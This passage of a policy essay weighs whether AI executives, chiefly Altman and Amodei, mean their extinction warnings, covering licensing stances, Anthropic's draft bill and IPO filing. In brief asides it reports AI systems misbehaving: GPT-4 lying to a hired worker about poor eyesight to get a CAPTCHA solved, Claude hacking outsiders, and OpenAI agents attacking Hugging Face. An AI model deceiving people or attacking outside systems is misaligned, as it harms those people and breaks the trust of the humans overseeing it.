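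Perhaps he always wanted licences only for very dangerous systems, and the models of 2025 did not qualify. That would fit his position of 22 May 2023. But he had also told the senators which capabilities would put a model over his threshold, and one example was the ability to help create novel biological agents. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create *known* biological threats. That falls short of his threshold, but models had come closer to it during the period in which he backed away from licensing.

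Altman may have thought that the federal government, not the states, should make the rules. OpenAI gave that reason in August 2024 for opposing SB 1047. But nine months later, Altman called a proposal for federal approval disastrous.

Competition is the best explanation for Altman's change of position. Chinese developers had narrowed the gap by early 2025, and Altman told senators that America was not far ahead. If delay had become more dangerous, someone who sincerely believed in the extinction risk could drop a policy that causes delay. The American lead was still small in 2026, when he again called for strong rules, but the common standards and international inspectorate he wanted need not involve approval before each release. On that reading, he changed his mind once, between 2023 and 2025, and has been fairly consistent since.

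The charge of contradiction therefore fails, and so does the charge that he cannot believe in the risk. He did, however, reverse his position on the policy he had recommended, at a time when the signs of danger he had named were getting closer. Competition may explain the reversal. But he asked for licensing when no bill was close to passing, and his company opposed a bill that was, so his general calls for regulation are a poor guide to which law he would accept.

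Altman has also been accused of telling Congress one thing and Europe the opposite. On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the Senate to require licences for AI, he said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. He made these remarks in public, and a person can want one law and dislike another. The threat was clumsy, but it doesn't prove the accusation.

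### Anthropic: nine charges and a draft bill

In mid-October 2026 the press obtained a draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that Anthropic's response to the backlash still missed the main issue. Amodei answered him at length two days later, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi reprints Calvin's nine charges and summarises Amodei's answers. The table groups the charges, and its verdicts come from applying the five steps.

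| Calvin's charge | Amodei's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An in-house chip team, and $500 billion in deals for computing power | Ordinary business that predates his call for a slowdown | Fails |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, and Anthropic spends heavily on speeding up its research | The same | Fails while no common rule exists |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone | It needed flexibility | Succeeds as a broken promise, fails as a conflict of beliefs |
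| A new compliance framework binds nothing that the company does internally | It needed flexibility | Unproven |
| A letter to Congress blamed Claude's hacking of outsiders on misconfigured tests and not on misaligned goals | Could have been handled better | Succeeds, though Anthropic later backed away from the claim |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better | Succeeds |
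| The draft bill | Could have been handled better | Succeeds in part |

#### Calling for a slowdown while speeding up

Amodei's answer about the chips and the research is incomplete. A start date before September explains why the company began a project but not why it is continuing the work. The coordination premise is a better defence, since he asked the whole industry to slow down, not just Anthropic.

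NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports the most striking evidence for the charge, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed within a year. Most of that year came before Amodei's September essay, however, so the finding can't show that he ignored his own advice. A similar report in late 2027 would be a much better test. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the company had removed details of what drives the speed-up, partly because they would give others a roadmap for going faster. Withholding those details is consistent with a sincere wish to slow the field, but also with protecting trade secrets.

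The deals for computing power make it harder for Amodei to keep his promise to stop if safety proves impossible, because a company that owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars needs the revenue from new models to pay them.

#### Second place

The comment that safety is impossible from second place comes closest to a plain contradiction. It implies that Anthropic has to lead whatever the consequences, but Amodei has conceded that the Race to the Top can also work from behind. The two claims cannot both be literally true. The concession is the more careful one, and it removes one of the company's best excuses for moving fast.

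#### The draft bill

Mowshowitz collected angry responses to the draft in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, on thezvi. Most of the anger concerned two parts of the draft. The first would let a federal official have a model blocked only if there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and only if the official showed that nothing less would prevent it. The court would also have to consider the harm to the developer. The second seemed to stop states from suspending a model themselves. Calvin objected that a company that warns AI could kill everyone had drafted a bill that would make it harder than it is now for a court to stop a frontier model.

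Zeteo put the charge more crudely, writing that Anthropic thinks an AI model should be allowed to kill up to 50 people, and set this beside Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk. This version fails because setting a threshold for emergency powers doesn't permit killings below it, and Anthropic says it took the number from California law. An AI that might kill eight billion people would also meet a threshold of 50. The word "imminent" is a much bigger problem for someone who fears extinction, since the danger may not look imminent until it is too late.

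Charlie Bullock, a researcher on AI law, suggested a premise that makes sense of the high bar: a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse a power to shut down its models. Anthropic had reason to worry about this because it had clashed publicly with the Department of War in February. The premise is plausible, and it explains why someone afraid of AI might still want courts to restrain federal officials. So the charge of inconsistency against the high bar fails, although the bar may well be bad policy.

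But distrust of the federal government is a reason to leave the states' powers alone, and the draft would have taken some of them away. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, gave a different reason for overriding state law, quoted on thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation, so overriding state law may be necessary to pass a federal one. That would justify the override if the federal standard were strong. Under Anthropic's own framework of June 2026, Congress should override the states only with a regime at least as rigorous as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, pointed out that the draft was weaker than the framework. Cimino said the company would revise the language to match the framework's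 intentions, which more or less concedes Bores's point. No set of premises makes the draft's override of state law consistent, so the charge succeeds on that part.

Amodei's opposition in June 2025 to a ten-year ban on state AI laws does not support a similar charge of inconsistency, though critics could say that he now wanted the same thing. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he objected to blocking the states *without* a federal plan and asked for a federal transparency standard, which the 2026 draft at least contained.

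#### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei's main defence is a list of nine decisions that he says lost Anthropic money or political favour and made AI safer. They include strict biological safeguards that annoy scientists who are paying customers, a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, and the four-month hold on Mythos. In June he also called for the government to have the power to block releases, and he says this brought intense attacks.

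These costs are real and hard to explain if the company cares only about profit. But most of them concern misuse or China, and a company that didn't fear losing control of its models might have made many of the same choices. The call for a power to block releases bears most directly on extinction, but the October draft then put conditions on that power.

In a statement called "MisAnthropic" on 18 November, the Center for AI Safety also accused Anthropic of double-dealing. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports the claim that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of California's 2025 law than the one that passed. The amendments that Anthropic's lobbyists requested would settle this, and without them the charge is unproven.

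Soares makes the best general argument against Anthropic. He isn't sure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because one would build it more safely than competitors. But he thinks anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. This is the fifth step applied to Anthropic's own premise. A company that builds the technology because it can't stop others from building it should push harder than anyone for a law that could stop them, so the draft bill is a more serious matter than the chips or the computing deals.

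Someone who fears extinction can run Anthropic without inconsistency, but the company was inconsistent in October, when it asked Congress for less than its own stated premises required. Amodei's proposals of 30 November are stronger. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists among them a government power to block models it considers unsafe and safety thresholds that developers must meet before advancing further. If Anthropic's lobbyists take those terms to the new Congress in January, the October draft will look like the mistake that Amodei more or less says it was, but another weak bill will make his reason for building AI at all much harder to believe.

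## Whether the warnings are sincere

Many people reject Amodei's reasons for building AI because they don't believe he fears it. When executives warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

The fact that executives keep building AI is weak evidence that they don't believe their own warnings, since a sincere executive may have other reasons to build it. It also doesn't explain why someone who thought AI was harmless would tell the world, including his own customers, that it might kill everyone. Critics have suggested three motives for doing so.

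| Explanation | Supposed benefit to the company | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Customers and investors pay more for a product that sounds powerful | Exaggerated warnings that raise sales or share prices |
| Regulatory capture | Rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot | Steady support for strict rules that weigh most on small developers |
| Distraction | Less pressure over harms that AI already causes | Less concern about those harms among people who hear the warnings |

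### Warnings as marketing

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, gives the fullest recent version of the marketing explanation in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. If AI can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

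Jacob Coxon had anticipated this, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces. Serazio thinks the risk can be real and that the warnings help to sell AI anyway, "intentional or not", and he doesn't accuse Coxon of lying. His argument is about the effect of the warnings, so it can't show what Coxon or Amodei believes.

A stronger version is that the companies exaggerate, and some evidence supports it. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a system card, a document describing the model's tests and failures. In the card's best-known story, the model persuades a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the human prompts and interventions that helped the model, and suggests that such stories may be "the best advertising money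 can't buy". The omission made GPT-4 look more cunning than it was. A sincerely alarmed researcher might have told the story the same way, but the omission is a good reason to check the details of the companies' frightening anecdotes.

The explanation is less convincing when applied to investors. According to The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), bankers for the companies preparing to sell shares wanted the fear toned down. If fear made shares more valuable, the companies would have had reason to play it up. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), the investment analyst Trevor Noren says that misbehaving models give small investors "every reason to question" whether the companies can keep growing. The same article reports that Sam Altman signalled OpenAI would not go public while safety risks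 were mounting.

The heads of some other companies also gain when AI sounds powerful, but they dispute the warnings of extinction. Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration* quotes Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, calling predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense". Mark Zuckerberg argued in August that such concerns are overstated.

The most plausible form of the marketing explanation is that fear of AI in general might help whichever company seems most careful, and that Anthropic presents itself as that company. Anthropic told prospective investors that it believed the market would reward trustworthy AI. But a bank that chooses Claude because it leaks fewer secrets is paying for reliability, and warnings about extinction may do little to win its business.

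The timing of the warnings doesn't fit a sales campaign especially well either. In April, Olson (2026) called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, but thought that talk of human extinction had gone out of fashion and that executives had moved on to frightening people about their jobs. Extinction returned to the headlines after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Marketers could have exploited the attack, but ordinary alarm explains the return at least as well.

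The warnings may help companies recruit as well as sell. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the extinction arguments as science fiction and says they help the leading laboratories attract "certain types of folks" (Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*). If he is right about the recruiting, the warnings would attract employees who believe them, so this motive, unlike the others, makes it more likely that employees are sincere.

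### Warnings as a route to friendly rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation.

In many industries, regulation costs small companies a larger share of their revenue than it costs large ones. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in tests and lawyers. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion a year, but half of revenue for a start-up with $40 million. The large company could therefore welcome a rule that seems to burden it.

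Altman's 2023 request for licences fits this explanation fairly well, although he wanted them only above a certain scale. But in 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", which he probably would not have said if he wanted licensing to keep out competitors. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would have made it harder for officials to block any frontier model, including a new competitor's, so it looks more like an ordinary attempt to keep regulation light.

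Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to frontier developers, most of which are now very large companies. A critic could answer that it would also apply to a smaller company as soon as it caught up, which is when the leaders would most want to slow it down. That is a fair reason to look closely at thresholds and exemptions whether or not Amodei is sincere, because a well-meant rule can still protect the companies that proposed it.

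Warning about extinction has also been a poor way to win over the current American government, whose president calls the fear of rogue AI a hoax. The Greek news site Newsbeast, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic told investors its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts, and visa decisions that affect its staff. Executives who hoped for friendly rules in 2023 could not have foreseen all this, but these risks make regulatory capture an unlikely reason for repeating the warnings in 2026.

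### Warnings as a distraction

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, sets aside what the executives believe and argues that talk of existential risk gives them a convenient way to avoid the harms that AI already causes. She finds the timing suspicious because the September warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

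Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the scientific findings against smoking by asking for more research. They wanted doubt about a present danger, while AI companies, in his view, flood the debate with possible future dangers. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes a BBC article in which the linguist Emily Bender describes the same tactic as "look over here". Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* excerpts the same article and includes tech leaders' reply that safety is a top priority whether the danger comes now or later.

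The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this explanation in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described immediate effects on society such as biased decisions, or stressed AI's benefits. They then said how much various dangers worried them.

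The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. Participants also remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, which fits the American poll of October 2026 in which far more people saw a high risk to jobs than to human survival.

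But warnings could also divert newspaper space and legislative time, which are limited. A senator could read about extinction, care just as much about biased hiring software as before, and still give the year's only AI hearing to superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi also measured the effect of a few headlines, while Lennard and Kayser-Bril are describing years of coverage. Researchers could test the rest of their claim by comparing hearings, news stories and bills about present harms before and after each wave of warnings. Bernie Sanders, at least, has used the warnings to support a halt to new data centres, one of the causes Lennard fears they will displace.

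### Alexander's three replies

Alexander considers all three explanations clearly false. He replies that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that the company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

#### Worry outside the companies

The AI Impacts survey is good evidence for his first reply. Most respondents, by his account, were academics with no company affiliation, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs a $3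 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

So AI companies did not invent the fear of extinction, and people can hold it without profiting from it, but this doesn't settle the motives of those who do profit. Every independent forecaster may agree with an ice-cream seller who warns of a heatwave, but their agreement doesn't show whether he is thinking of his customers' health or his sales.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball questions how independent the outside opinion is. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations the rest of us can't understand, and that executives now seem to believe the myth themselves. His account explains how a warning can be both self-serving and sincere, though the two are usually treated as alternatives. It explains the origin of the fear less well because, as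 Ball notes, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published before either OpenAI or Anthropic was founded.

People inside the companies disagree too. In September 2026 the BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and doubted the warnings. According to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report, some of them replied "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon thought his fear was exaggerated because it lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

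Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding an AI safety research company, gave a milder explanation for the jokes. He said people in the industry had spent years discussing the idea that AI would kill everyone. He also named dangers he takes seriously, such as hackers getting around a model's safeguards.

These interviews count against Coxon's sweeping claim that "the people building AI" expect it might kill us all, but they don't show that those who say so are pretending. The sceptics are also few compared with the more than 1,300 frontier laboratory employees who signed the July letter on pacing development (Fortune, 2026).

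#### Warnings that came before the companies

Alexander's second reply offers better evidence about individual executives. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to stop superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate as their number grew, because he feared an arms race in which they would neglect safety.

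That year he also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that might eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If Hedley remembers correctly, Brockman was the executive most interested in winning, and he saw little commercial use for the warning.

Nobody could have held these views in 2013 in order to sell Claude, which did not yet exist. But a sincere belief can become useful later, and a person may then repeat it more often or keep only the parts that suit him. The early record shows that Amodei thought AI was dangerous and that developers should cooperate, but it can't show that he would have thought a company like Anthropic should race at the frontier if he had never had the chance to run one. Self-interest is more likely to have shaped his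 belief that such a company should race than his warning about the danger.

#### Plots that would be foolish

His third reply has become stronger since 2023, because the companies' warnings have helped to inspire the Sanders–Casar bill, which threatens executives with prison, and have given employees a reason to resign. Executives who only wanted to impress customers could have talked about curing cancer instead.

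Still, companies do adopt foolish strategies, and a strategy that ends badly can benefit a company for a few years first. The reply is a strong argument against a coordinated plot, which someone would have to plan and would presumably abandon once it backfired. It is much less convincing if the warnings are a habit, because executives who have received attention, recruits and invitations to Congress for them may keep giving them without ever asking whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

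### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus, in which it had to describe the dangers of AI to potential investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that almost a third of the 335 pages deal with risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted only 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

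The length of the risk list proves little. Companies list every danger they can think of, partly so that investors can't later accuse them of hiding one, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that sprawling lists are common. The tone is more informative. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings of extinction help sell shares. The filing is also much calmer than Amodei's essays, and although securities lawyers prefer bland language, a critic could reasonably ask why investors got the milder version.

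The prospectus gave investors little reason to expect long delays for the sake of safety. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but slow down in other ways only if the whole industry did. The company also claimed that it would lose to rivals if it failed to automate the improvement of its own models. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that in an earlier draft, the company called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier.

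Wang and Soni add that, according to a figure Anthropic had published separately, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. This understates the effort, because some safety work needs people more than chips. Yet if a company's main reason for being at the frontier is to make AI safer, one would expect the share to be higher, or at least to rise quickly.

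The founders can't easily blame shareholders for this, because they jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public investors will have no say in how the company is run. The founders' control makes their choices better evidence of what they want, though they still face financial pressure because Anthropic must pay for most of its computing contracts whether it uses them or not. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly" (Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

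### The share price on 30 November

Amodei described Anthropic's delays as costly in the essay that announced the six-week training delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The Associated Press reported that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. Scripps News put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so a rise of that size is worth roughly $200 billion.

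A rise like this fits the marketing explanation, but it also fits several others. Investors may have thought that better security would prevent an expensive accident, or that Amodei's proposals made a tolerable law more likely. They may also have been buying back in after the share had fallen a long way since its first day of trading, or responding to unrelated news. The price alone doesn't show which explanation is right. According to Lennard, AI shares had fallen in September during the wave of warnings, although calls for a slowdown and reports of hacking could also have caused that fall.

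Amodei could not have counted on the rise, so it is poor evidence of his motive. But it weakens the argument that the delay proves his sincerity, because that argument depends on the delay being a sacrifice, and Anthropic's owners ended the day richer than they began it.

### Sincerity and truth

Whether an executive means his warnings about AI is a separate question from whether AI will kill anyone. A hypocrite can be right about AI, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about cigarettes, and an executive who is honest about his fears can still be wrong.

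The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats these questions separately. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against people trying to discredit him, and thinks Coxon's three years at OpenAI and Anthropic put him in a good position to report what people there think. Marcus still rejects the forecast and calls the constant focus on the end of the world harmful.

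Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* criticises left-leaning sceptics who reflexively dismissed the warnings as an attempt to scare people. It criticises insiders almost as strongly, for giving probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate and for mostly knowing little about the fields in which they expect the disaster to start. An engineer can be honest and well informed about a model without having any special knowledge of whether it could make a virus that kills everyone.

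Sincerity matters to people who rely on the insiders' word. Axios notes that the laboratories work with models weeks before the public sees them, and see early signs months ahead of what future models will do. A researcher with that access who raises an alarm gives outsiders some evidence of a danger they can't yet observe, but only if the alarm is sincere.

Even sincere alarm is weaker evidence when the people who feel it did not form their views independently. If AI companies attract recruits who already fear AI, as Guerrero-Saade suggests, then a thousand worried employees do not amount to a thousand separate judgements, because some of them reached their conclusion before they saw any unreleased model. Their testimony would be more useful if they said what they had seen at work that changed their minds, and by how much. Outsiders could then check part of it against evidence that doesn't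 depend on anyone's sincerity, such as the independent reports on the Hugging Face attack.
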